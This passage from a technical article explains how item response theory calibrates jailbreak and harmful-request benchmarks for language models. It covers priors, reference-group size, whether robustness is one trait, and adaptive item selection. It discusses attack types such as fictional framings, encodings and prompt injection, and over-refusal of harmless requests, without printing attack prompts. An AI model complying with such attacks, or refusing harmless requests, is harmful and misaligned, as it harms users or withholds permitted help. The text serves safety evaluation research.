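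leave every predicted probability the same, so no amount of data can decide between the two versions. Reversing the sign of every θ, b and a has no effect on the predictions either, although it would put the most robust model at the bottom of the scale. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, rule this out by not allowing a to be negative. The usual convention of a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 settles the rest.

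The normal curve is convenient but may be wrong. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) points out that the assumed distribution can affect the item values. This is a concern for language models because a reference group might well consist of one cluster with heavy safety training and another with hardly any, which a single normal curve would describe badly.

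Bayesian methods also put a prior distribution on the item values and report a range of plausible values for each. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the item parameters normal priors and estimates the centers and widths of those priors from the data. This pulls the estimates for items with little data toward the average. The most exact way to fit such a model is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which is slow because it draws thousands of samples. Variational inference is faster because it uses a simpler distribution close to the right one. The extra computation doesn't always improve predictions. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, maximum likelihood needed far less computation than an MCMC method and predicted unseen answers as well or slightly better.

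### Attacks that split the models perfectly

Suppose six models have θ values of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the three weaker ones fail an attack while the three stronger ones pass it. With b = 0, the formula gives this pattern a probability of 16% if a = 1, 40% if a = 2 and 99% if a = 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. The best-fitting curve is a vertical step, which fits the data equally well anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

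When an attack separates strong models from weak ones without error in a group of six, the split could be due to luck, even if the attack's true discrimination (a) is only 1. The next model tested may well break the pattern. Perfect or nearly perfect splits are more common in small reference groups.

Very flat items cause the opposite problem. Fitting programs generally estimate a slope a and an intercept d, then calculate the difficulty as b = −d/a. If d is −0.1, a slope of 0.05 gives a difficulty of 2, while a slope of 0.02 gives a difficulty of 5, although the two curves are nearly the same. Takayama and Shimizu warn that one such item can dominate an average difficulty. In their MMLU data, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had a fitted slope of exactly zero, even with thousands of models in the sample.

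The usual remedy is a prior that makes extreme values less likely. For the six models above, a log-normal prior centered on a = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for ln a, lowers the best estimate from infinity to about 1.4 (calculated on the logarithmic scale). The prior has this much influence because there are only six models; data from several hundred would mostly override it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on the discrimination parameter a and a normal prior on the intercept. To measure how much the priors helped, they randomly split the language models into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. Averaged over ten random splits, the items calibrated without priors kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38%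 on HarmBench, two of the harmful-request benchmarks. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

The losses are so large because picking the 25 items with the steepest estimated slopes favors items whose slopes were overestimated by chance. An adaptive test selects items in a similar way, and it weights them by the square of the estimated discrimination, a. If an item's true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, then at its difficulty the item provides only about 8% of the information that the estimate implies. If the true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the item provides 46% of that information.

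The improvement is real, but retention alone is not enough to show it, because a prior strong enough to make every item equally steep would bring retention to 100% and erase the differences between items that the tester wanted to measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their priors left most item values unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly pulled in extreme values.

### Few models and many prompts

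Examiners have long had rules of thumb for how many test-takers they need. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) cites earlier work finding that estimates are more accurate with more than 500 people and more than 20 questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) says that calibrating a large examination may take several thousand test-takers. AI benchmarks, by contrast, have many questions but few models to answer them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents an archive of more than 160,000 items, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

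Adding prompts doesn't make up for having too few models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the estimated item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add to the number of distinct models.

The table gives approximate standard errors for an attack with a = 1, calculated from the two-parameter formula. The calculation assumes that θ is normally distributed in the reference group and, generously, that the tester already knows every model's θ.

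| Models in the reference group | Error in b, when b = 0 | Error in a, when b = 0 | Error in b, when b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Results from 192 models are enough to give a useful estimate of difficulty for a medium-difficulty attack. Only about 7% of the group, or 13 or 14 models, resists an attack with b = 3. With so few passes, a tester can't tell whether the attack is extremely hard or only fairly hard with a shallow curve, and the error in its estimated difficulty is five times as large as for the medium-difficulty attack. This is a particular problem for robustness testing because the difficulty estimates are least certain for the strongest attacks.

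In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural network called a pseudo-Siamese estimator on simulated data, where the true values are known. They generated response matrices under three IRT models, using item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, and tested 18,000 conditions. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few language models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. Sets of safety-tested models are likely to be both small and non-normal in ability.

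Bulut also reports from the same work that thirty test-takers are too few to recover item values well, and that testers should simulate data from their own fitted model to see whether their procedure recovers the values they put in. That check is more useful than a single minimum for all tests, since the number of models needed depends on how hard the attacks are and how steep their response curves are.

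Bulut followed the advice with simulated leaderboards of roughly 27 to 54 agents, using a model with one parameter per item. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, this still leaves a typical error of about 0.4, much like the error in the first row of the table. The estimates are accurate enough to rank tasks by difficulty, but not to be treated as exact.

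IRT software can fail even with data from many models. Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a standard IRT package, on six benchmarks that 2,211 models had taken. It failed to converge on all four benchmarks with more than 1,000 items, which they attributed to ill-conditioned data (near-constant answers are a typical cause). The py-irt package, which uses variational inference, was much less accurate than the other methods in their simulations. Their own method replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current estimate, optimizes that function, and repeats. It ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest competitor. This solves the computing problem but adds no information to an estimate based on 14 passes.

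Later uses of the item values should also account for their uncertainty, which some tools don't report. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds error estimates to a neural method whose earlier evaluations relied on point estimates. Even testers who have the errors often treat the calibrated items as exact when calculating a new model's θ, as Takayama and Shimizu do in one comparison. The standard error of θ then tends to be too small because it leaves out the item errors.

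### Choosing the number of parameters and checking the fit

With so few models, every extra parameter has to earn its place. Two common criteria for judging this are AIC and BIC, for both of which lower is better:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the model's highest likelihood, and n is the number of test-takers. With about 170 language models, ln n is about 5.1, so an extra parameter raises the penalty by 2 points under AIC and about 5.1 under BIC.

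Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared item response models with one to four parameters on each of eight benchmarks. The two-parameter model had a lower (better) AIC than the one-parameter model on all eight, but the one-parameter model had the lower BIC on every benchmark except Health-ORSC, which has the fewest items. On AdvBench, for example, the two-parameter model's AIC was lower by 1,005 points. That model has about 520 extra parameters, one discrimination for each item, and the penalty for each is a little over 3 points larger under BIC than under AIC. This adds about 1,640 points in total, so the one-parameter model's BIC was lower by 632 points.

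A guessing floor improved the fit only on HarmBench, and only under AIC, not BIC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient judge produced the floor there. The four-parameter model adds a ceiling below 100%, so that even a very robust model sometimes fails. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model because the fitting program failed to find the best values. With the best values it would fit at least as well, since setting its ceiling to 100% gives the three-parameter model.

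Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept the two-parameter model. They argue that BIC favored a simpler model because it penalizes each parameter heavily, and that the roughly tenfold spread in discrimination is too large to ignore. But some of that spread must be noise, because the estimates for the most discriminating items dropped so much in the split-half test without priors. Truong and colleagues, who used up to 172 models and 22 datasets, chose the one-parameter model. Their two- and three-parameter models predicted answers no better, which they say is probably because they had so few test-takers.

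A one-parameter model is a two-parameter model with a prior so strong that every item has the same discrimination, *a*. A moderate prior falls between this and estimating each item's *a* freely, and seems sensible for a couple of hundred language models.

Discrimination hardly affects the ranking when every language model answers all the items. On 166 runs of coding agents, Bulut found that the two-parameter model fitted better than the one-parameter model under both AIC and BIC, yet their ability estimates correlated at 0.995. Discrimination matters much more when a program has to choose a few items out of thousands.

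AIC and BIC only compare models with each other, so the best of the four could still fit badly. Truong and colleagues tested fit directly by hiding 20% of the answers, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The one-parameter model reached 0.85 on the answers used for fitting and 0.83 on the hidden ones, a small gap that indicates little overfitting. But most of this predictive power came from differences in difficulty between questions, so a high AUC is weak evidence that the θ values are right. Testers can also check individual items by grouping the language models by θ and comparing each group's pass rate with the fitted curve. This reveals attacks that stronger models fail more often than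 weaker ones.

### Related models and the choice of reference group

Marginal maximum likelihood treats the reference models as independent draws from a population. Of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 are Qwen models from Alibaba, and the list includes both "gpt-4o-mini" and a dated version of it. When the researchers retested 16 entries, two of them disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of the items, while each disagreed with its own earlier answers on about 10%, so the two were probably the same model under different names.

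A copy adds a row to the matrix and almost no information. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because people in the same household or school also resemble each other. If N models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between relatives in whatever θ doesn't explain, the effective sample size is about

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 192 models in families of 12 and a within-family correlation ρ of 0.2 (a value chosen only for illustration), the effective sample size is 192/(1 + 11 × 0.2), or 60 models. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for jailbreaks. It could be higher for some attacks if models that share training data also share particular weaknesses.

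There is some evidence of family patterns in other data. Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average score on one MMLU subject for thousands of models from a public leaderboard, and found several separate bands instead of a single curve. Models derived from Mistral made up most of the upper band, so they had higher estimated abilities than other models with the same average score. Takayama and Shimizu note that the models on the leaderboard were not all developed independently.

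Similarity between models in the same family also affects the split-half test. A random split puts Qwen models in both halves, so an attack that happens to separate Qwen models from the rest will do so in both. A stricter test would keep each family in one half, which might well lower the 68% and 76%.

Even when the models are independent, an attack's difficulty is relative to the group of models used to calibrate it. Suppose an attack has a = 1 and b = 1 in a calibration on older models. A tester then recalibrates it on newer models whose average θ is 1.5 units higher on the old scale and whose standard deviation is half as large. The new difficulty is (1 − 1.5)/0.5, or −1, and the new discrimination is 0.5. The same attack has gone from hard to easy. This shift is harmless once the tester knows how to convert between the two scales, which can be estimated from items or models that both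 calibrations share.

Changing the reference group can also alter results in ways that no change of origin or unit can undo. For example, weak models may pass an encoded request only because they can't read it, while many stronger models decode it and comply. In a reference group with both kinds, weaker models are more likely to pass, so the best-fitting discrimination is negative, or zero if the program forbids negative values. In a group of only capable models, the same attack might separate robust models from vulnerable ones very well. A tester who wants to measure the newest systems therefore needs a reference group that resembles them, but such models are always the scarcest.

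### Predicting difficulty from the text

Calibrating one new attack on 192 models takes 192 responses and 192 judgments, and attackers keep inventing new attacks. Having experts rate the difficulty would take less work, but in educational testing, expert ratings agree only weakly with difficulties estimated from students' answers, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*

Truong and colleagues proposed predicting a question's difficulty from its text, which they call amortized calibration. A language model, Llama 3 8B, turns each question into a list of 4,096 numbers (an embedding) that represents its content, and a linear formula converts these numbers into a difficulty. The researchers fit the formula inside the EM algorithm, so the maximization step adjusts one shared set of weights instead of a separate difficulty for every question. Once the weights are fitted, the formula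 can predict a new question's difficulty before anyone collects answers to it.

They tested this on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, including tests of safety, knowledge and reasoning. On both fitted and held-out data, the predicted difficulties gave AUC values close to those from ordinary calibration, and the ability estimates were of similar quality. The formula therefore greatly reduces the work of calibrating new questions of the kinds it was fitted on.

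Predicting difficulty from a question's text is less reliable for new kinds of question. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) used 11 scenarios from the same collection of datasets, such as mathematics and factual recall. They trained a more flexible text-based model on one scenario and tested it on another. The model was good at ranking questions within a scenario by how likely a given language model was to answer them correctly, but across scenarios its ranking was often close to chance. Each reported figure is the 90th percentile over the language models, so nine models in ten did no better. Predictions of which language model would do best on a given question transferred somewhat better.

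For robustness testing, a new attack method is probably more like a new scenario than another question from an existing scenario. A formula trained on fictional framings might predict the difficulty of another fictional framing well but be useless for encodings. The text of an attack prompt is also less informative, because whether an attack works depends partly on what a developer trained the model to resist, which the prompt doesn't reveal. Even for ordinary examinations, *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) concludes that text holds meaningful but incomplete information about difficulty.

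Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. For each request, the model wrote 64 candidates, and they kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. On test requests, the predicted difficulty missed the target by 0.15 on average, but this figure leaves out any error in the prediction formula. In a better test, they generated new questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and collected answers from 35 models. For the eight models left out of calibration, ability estimates from the generated and original questions correlated at about 0.81. This is encouraging, although eight models are very few for estimating a correlation.

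A predicted difficulty may be most useful as the center of a prior. A tester could begin with the difficulty predicted from a new attack's text, give it a wide margin of error, and update the estimate using the first few dozen models' responses.

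## Whether robustness is one trait or several

The calibration methods so far give each language model a single θ. This is misleading if a model can resist one sort of attack well and another badly. Suppose an item bank contains fictional framings and encoded requests, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Model A has a robustness of 1 against the framings and −1 against the encodings, and model B has the reverse. On a test with 80% framings, A passes 64% of the items and B passes 36%. On a test with 80% encodings, the two figures swap, so the ranking depends on the mix of attacks. IRT was supposed to solve this problem, but correcting for difficulty doesn't help here because every item has the same difficulty.

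### How to test for a single trait

If one trait explains the differences between models, a model that passes one item should be more likely to pass each of the others. A tester can check this from the table of correlations between items. Each eigenvalue of the correlation table measures how much of the total variation lies along one independent direction, and with four items the eigenvalues add up to four. The table below gives calculated values for two pairs of items.

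| Correlation within each pair | Correlation between pairs | Eigenvalues | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.6, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 |

All four items in the top row measure the same thing, while the pairs in the bottom row have nothing in common. A common rule of thumb is to accept a single trait if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second.

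Large eigenvalues can also arise by chance, especially when there are few models and many items. With 81 models and 398 items, random answers would give a largest eigenvalue of about 10. Parallel analysis accounts for this by generating many random datasets of the same size and keeping only the real eigenvalues that exceed nearly all the random ones of the same rank. It can still count too many traits when there are far fewer models than items. For this reason, when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied a version of it to 5,055 safety items and kept 22 eigenvalues, they treated that number as an upper limit.

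Factor analysis proposes a set of underlying traits, called factors, that would produce the observed correlations. Each score has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly they are related. With one factor, the predicted correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72. Fit indices summarize how far the predictions are from the data. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit directly, and a value below 0.06 conventionally counts as a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which nothing is correlated, and should be above 0.95.

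Multidimensional IRT works with the individual answers instead. With two traits, the two-parameter model becomes

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))),

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits and d is an intercept that sets how easy it is. Extra traits always improve the best possible fit to the data used for fitting, so testers compare predictions of data they have held back. They can hold back scattered answers or whole language models. Holding back whole models is the harder test, because the item values then have to describe a model that had no part in setting them.

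Finally, a tester can fit a single trait and examine the residuals. If the fit gives a model a 70% chance of passing an item, the residual is 0.3 when the model passes and −0.7 when it fails. Yen's Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all models. Values near zero suggest that θ accounts for everything the items share, and values above about 0.2 suggest that they have something else in common.

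### The case for one trait

The largest dataset supporting a single trait comes from Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, covering 18 categories of harm. They collected ten responses to every prompt in every language from each of 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million in all. The paper is mainly about differences between languages, but Zhang and colleagues first checked whether one θ per configuration was reasonable.

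The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the threshold of three. The 18 categories of harm were strongly correlated, so a configuration that refused requests about weapons also tended to refuse requests about fraud. The average Q3 was 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories. Both are close to zero, which suggests that the categories hardly matter once θ is known.

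Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. They cite research which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. That finding fits their result but doesn't imply it, because every model could control refusal through a single direction and still differ from the others in which topics trigger it. Describing the differences between models would then require several traits.

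The evidence was weaker on a second benchmark, XSafety, where the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. XSafety has different kinds of prompts, such as attempts to hijack a model's goal, but Zhang and colleagues also collected only one response per prompt. When they simulated answers from a known single trait, the first component recovered only 24% of the variation with one response per prompt, compared with 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty.

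A low correlation between two prompts is weak evidence against a single trait if each model has answered each prompt only once. Suppose two prompts measure the same trait, and half the models pass each prompt 90% of the time while the other half pass each 70% of the time. With one response per prompt, the correlation between the prompts is only about 0.06, because most of the variation is luck. It rises to 0.40 if the tester averages ten responses per prompt, and to 0.67 with thirty.

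A more serious problem is the small number of models. The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, most of them run at four sampling settings. Two configurations of the same base model differed by 0.044 in θ on average, compared with 0.465 for configurations of different models with similar failure rates, so the additional configurations mostly repeat the same 16 test-takers. Zhang and colleagues refitted their model with one configuration per base model and got almost the same ranking, but they checked only θ and the language results this way, not the eigenvalue ratio.

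With so few distinct models, one unusual family can produce much of the pattern. Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, and the eight that don't reason before answering gave unsafe responses to 35% of the English prompts. Failure rates outside the Grok family were between 2% and 12%. If a few configurations fail far more often on every prompt, all the prompts will correlate with one another, however much the other configurations differ. Repeating the test on the 45 configurations from other families would show whether the single trait is still there.

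*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) avoided near-duplicates from the start by choosing 114 models so that no two had answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

### The case for several traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the eight safety benchmarks described earlier and reached a different conclusion. They estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. The single factor fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, so only the three-factor solution passed the usual threshold.

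The first factor, named refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of harmful requests in literary and other unusual styles at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and answering them counts as a pass. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89) and badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The second factor, truthfulness, was practically unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), and the third, contextual harm, was moderately related to it (0.65).

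The third factor is the least certain. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which have little subject matter in common but are the only two of the eight judged by simple text matching. Some of what they share may therefore be judging errors rather than a trait of the models. Parallel analysis kept either two or three factors depending on the version used, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

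They also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the item-level answers and tested it on held-out models. For these models, the table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted IRT model assigned to the observed outcomes, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.

| Traits | Typical probability of the observed answer | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
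| 3 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

BIC is lowest with two traits. A second trait improves the prediction of any single answer very little, but over roughly 677,000 answers these small improvements add up to very strong evidence for it. A single θ can therefore be the wrong summary of a model even if it predicts most answers nearly as well as two would.

The negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard means that models that behave very differently can have the same average score. Suppose model A refuses 90% of the requests on each of two harmful-request benchmarks and answers 30% of harmless requests, while model B refuses 60% on each of the first two and answers 90% of the harmless ones. Both average 70% across the three scores.

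Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items could recover the ranking of models by their average score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The rank correlation with the full average was 0.79. When they reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing that sign raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 even when they picked the 25 items at random, a larger gain than any of their item-selection methods achieved over random choice.

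The reversed score is easier to measure, but it isn't a better measure of robustness because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything therefore scores highest. A tester who cares about both behaviors should report two scores or state how much each behavior counts.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Ten of the benchmarks test safety and six test general reasoning. The analysis did not use these categories, but the two main traits it found matched them fairly well.

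Some benchmarks measured something other than what their labels suggest. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones written to test for excessive refusal. The harmful prompts were associated mostly with the safety trait, and the harmless ones mostly with general reasoning. BBQ, a social bias test usually classed as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and almost not at all with safety.

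This differs somewhat from the eight-benchmark study, where the harmless requests were at the opposite end of the refusal trait. The choice of benchmarks may explain the difference. The analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning tests, so it had no reasoning trait to which the harmless requests could belong. Ai2 likewise warns that a different mix of evaluations could produce different traits from those it found. Its results also cover only models from March 2025 or earlier.

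### Whether the findings conflict

The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because the researchers analyzed different things. MultiJail contains only requests that its creators considered harmful. The eight benchmarks also cover truthfulness, health advice and harmless requests, and one trait is unlikely to explain all of those. The studies largely agree where they overlap, since a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is about what one would expect if refusing harmful requests were a single trait.

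It is less clear that this trait is robustness. MultiJail includes no deliberately harmless requests, so it can't distinguish models that recognize harm well from models that refuse readily in general. Zhang and colleagues found that 45 of its 315 prompts look harmless or mostly harmless. In the eight-benchmark study, the correlations with OR-Bench-Hard imply that refusal strictness explains about 45% to 59% of the variation in how well models handle harmless requests. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but some models could still be good at both refusing harmful requests and handling harmless ones.

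Refusing harmful requests may not be a single trait either. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are also lists of harmful requests, yet the factor analysis grouped them with contextual harm and truthfulness. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found more than one trait within HarmBench alone, using the published answers of 81 models to 398 of its items. The items are direct requests, requests with a longer context such as an email to respond to, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

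A model with a separate trait for each kind predicted held-out answers better than any single-trait model. It typically assigned the actual answer a probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the best single-trait model. Stewart and colleagues also report a much worse result for the ordinary single-trait two-parameter model, but that comparison is probably unfair. The two-parameter model fitted even the training answers worse than the simpler one-parameter model did, so the fitting program probably missed the best parameter values.

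Copyright requests were the most distinct, correlating at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two kinds. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items had much less to do with safety than the rest of the benchmark. Whether a model can reproduce a song's lyrics depends partly on whether it memorized them, so a model might pass simply because it didn't.

Direct and contextual requests were much more closely related, with a correlation of 0.785. After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating these two kinds still improved the predictions in all five random splits of the data, but only from about 74.6% to 75.7%. They tested the predictions on scattered held-out answers, which are easier to predict than the answers of a model held out entirely.

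A correlation of 0.785 would count as one trait by the eigenvalue rule. For two scores with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the ratio is

(1 + r)/(1 − r).

The ratio is 8.3 when r = 0.785, and it exceeds three for any correlation above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one trait dominates, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether a second trait improves predictions at all. For the same models, one trait can dominate and a second can still improve predictions.

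A single robustness score is good enough to separate a very robust model from a very weak one, but it is unreliable for ranking two models that are close together. If the correlation between θ for direct requests and θ for contextual requests is 0.785, two models with the same θ for direct requests will still typically differ by about 0.9 standard deviations in θ for contextual requests.

A second trait can also look like bias in the items. When Stewart and colleagues gave each model a single score, they found 13 items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal θ had different pass rates. When they scored the three kinds of request separately, only one such item remained. This would happen if the two companies' models were strong on different kinds of request, but the separate scores could also have hidden real bias.

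These studies provide little evidence about more distant kinds of attack. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted one trait to each of six safety benchmarks. They warn, however, that a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Nobody has tested whether one trait underlies resistance to direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections by giving all three to the same large group of models.

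A compromise is to estimate one general trait and a specific trait for each domain. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) does this for ordinary abilities, using data from a public leaderboard. Each domain's estimate draws on information from the others, which helps when a domain has few items. For robustness, the general trait could serve as an overall score, and the specific traits could show where a model is unusually weak.

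### Ordinary ability and robustness

A model may also fail an altered question because it never knew the answer. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the two-trait formula to separate this cause from a lack of robustness, with θ₁ as ordinary ability and θ₂ as adversarial robustness. A plain question has a large a₁ and an a₂ near zero. An attack has a large a₂, and its a₁ may be small or moderate.

Consider an altered multiple-choice question with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 0. Model A has high ability and low robustness (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = −1), while model B has average ability and high robustness (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1). In both cases a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ is 1, so both pass 73% of the time. The altered question alone can't tell them apart, but adding the original question can. If the alteration leaves a₁ unchanged, the log-odds of passing are a₁θ₁ + d₀ on the original and a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d₁ on the altered version. Subtracting one from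 the other gives

a₂θ₂ + d₁ − d₀,

and ordinary ability has dropped out. This is why tests of reworded questions need the originals as well.

A weakness of the formula is that a high value on one trait can make up for a low value on the other. It predicts that a model with θ₁ = −3 and θ₂ = 4 would also pass 73% of the time, but a model that doesn't know the answer can't give it, however well it copes with typos.

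Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the two traits with a figure based on simulated data, so the weak correlation it shows between them is an assumption. Ai2's results provide real evidence, at least for jailbreaks. Scores on two of its jailbreak benchmarks, JailbreakTrigger and Do-Anything-Now, correlated at about 0.9 in absolute value with the safety trait but only 0.27 and 0.20 with general reasoning. The two traits may be much more closely related for questions with typos or paraphrases, since a model that understands a question well should also handle an altered version better.

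### Many versions of one attack

Even if robustness is a single trait, the items can violate local independence. Testers often produce many versions of one harmful goal by translating it, rewording it or placing it in different fictional scenes. A model whose training happened to cover that goal will resist most of the versions, while another model with the same θ may comply with most of them.

The formula used earlier for families of related models also works for families of related items. If every goal has m versions, and ρ is the correlation between two versions' results after allowing for θ, the variance of the estimate grows by the design effect

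1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a test has 200 attacks, ten versions of each of 20 goals, and ρ is 0.3 (an illustrative value). The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 attacks provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. If a = 1 and the difficulties are close to the model's θ, a program that assumes independence would report a standard error of 0.14, but the true standard error is about 0.27.

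Writing more versions doesn't solve this. With 100 versions of each of the 20 goals, the test has 2,000 attacks but an effective number of only 65, and adding more versions can't raise that above 20/0.3, or about 67. Using 200 different goals with one version each would give an effective number of 200. Stanford AIMS Lab warns of a similar effect when a language model writes the items, because thousands of generated prompts may follow just a few templates.

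Near-copies also distort calibration. If a bank contains fifty versions of one phishing request, the fitted θ will partly measure resistance to that request. The items will seem to have high discrimination because responses to them are strongly correlated, so an adaptive test would tend to select them. The cluster can also appear as an additional trait in an eigenvalue test.

MultiJail's 3,150 prompts are translations of 315 originals. Zhang and colleagues reported low Q3 values (correlations between items' residuals), but they averaged them over categories of harm, not over versions of the same prompt, so the values don't settle whether the translations are independent. The residuals for a request about weapons and one about explosives may be unrelated even if those for the Thai and Korean versions of either request are closely related.

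A tester can check for this by calculating Q3 for pairs of versions that share a goal. If the values are high, the simplest remedy is to give each model only one version of each goal. If the tester wants to study the versions themselves, they can treat all the versions of a goal as one item and score the number of passes, or add a separate trait for each goal to the IRT model. Adding traits requires many more parameters, which are difficult to estimate with only a couple of hundred models.

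## How an adaptive test chooses the next item

A tester with a calibrated item bank doesn't have to send every model the same prompts. A model that has just resisted several attacks of difficulty 1 will almost certainly resist one of difficulty −2, so sending the easier attack wastes a response and a judgment. In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a program uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next item. Unlike an adaptive attacker, who rewrites a prompt to suit the target, the program selects from the calibrated prompts without changing them.

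### The basic cycle

Most adaptive tests follow the same steps, which Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, set out roughly as follows:

1. Start with an estimate of θ, usually 0, the average of the reference group.
2. Find the unused item that would be most informative at the current estimate.
3. Send it to the model.
4. Judge the response.
5. Estimate θ again from all the answers so far.
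6. Stop if the test has met its stopping rule. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Testers begin in different ways because they have no answers to go on yet. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers medical questions, picks the first item at random. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) gives every model the same ten questions before it adapts. A tester could also start a new version of a model at its predecessor's θ. The choice matters little in a long test, since a bad start wastes only a few items.

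A more practical drawback is that each step has to wait until the judge has scored the previous one. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that these rounds make a test take longer, even when it uses fewer prompts. Sending items in small batches shortens the wait, but the program then chooses most of each batch with a slightly outdated estimate.

### Fisher information and the standard error

Fisher information measures how much an item's answer narrows the estimate of θ. For the two-parameter model it is

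I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the chance that a model at θ passes the item. P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing, and it shrinks toward zero as the result becomes predictable. Discrimination enters as a square, so doubling a makes a well-matched item four times as informative.

Suppose a model is at θ = 0 and two attacks both have a = 1.5. The first has b = 0, so P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625. The second has b = 2, so P is about 0.047 and the information is about 0.10. The model will nearly always fail the second attack, so the tester learns very little from seeing it fail.

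When the items are locally independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of θ is

SE = 1/√(total information).

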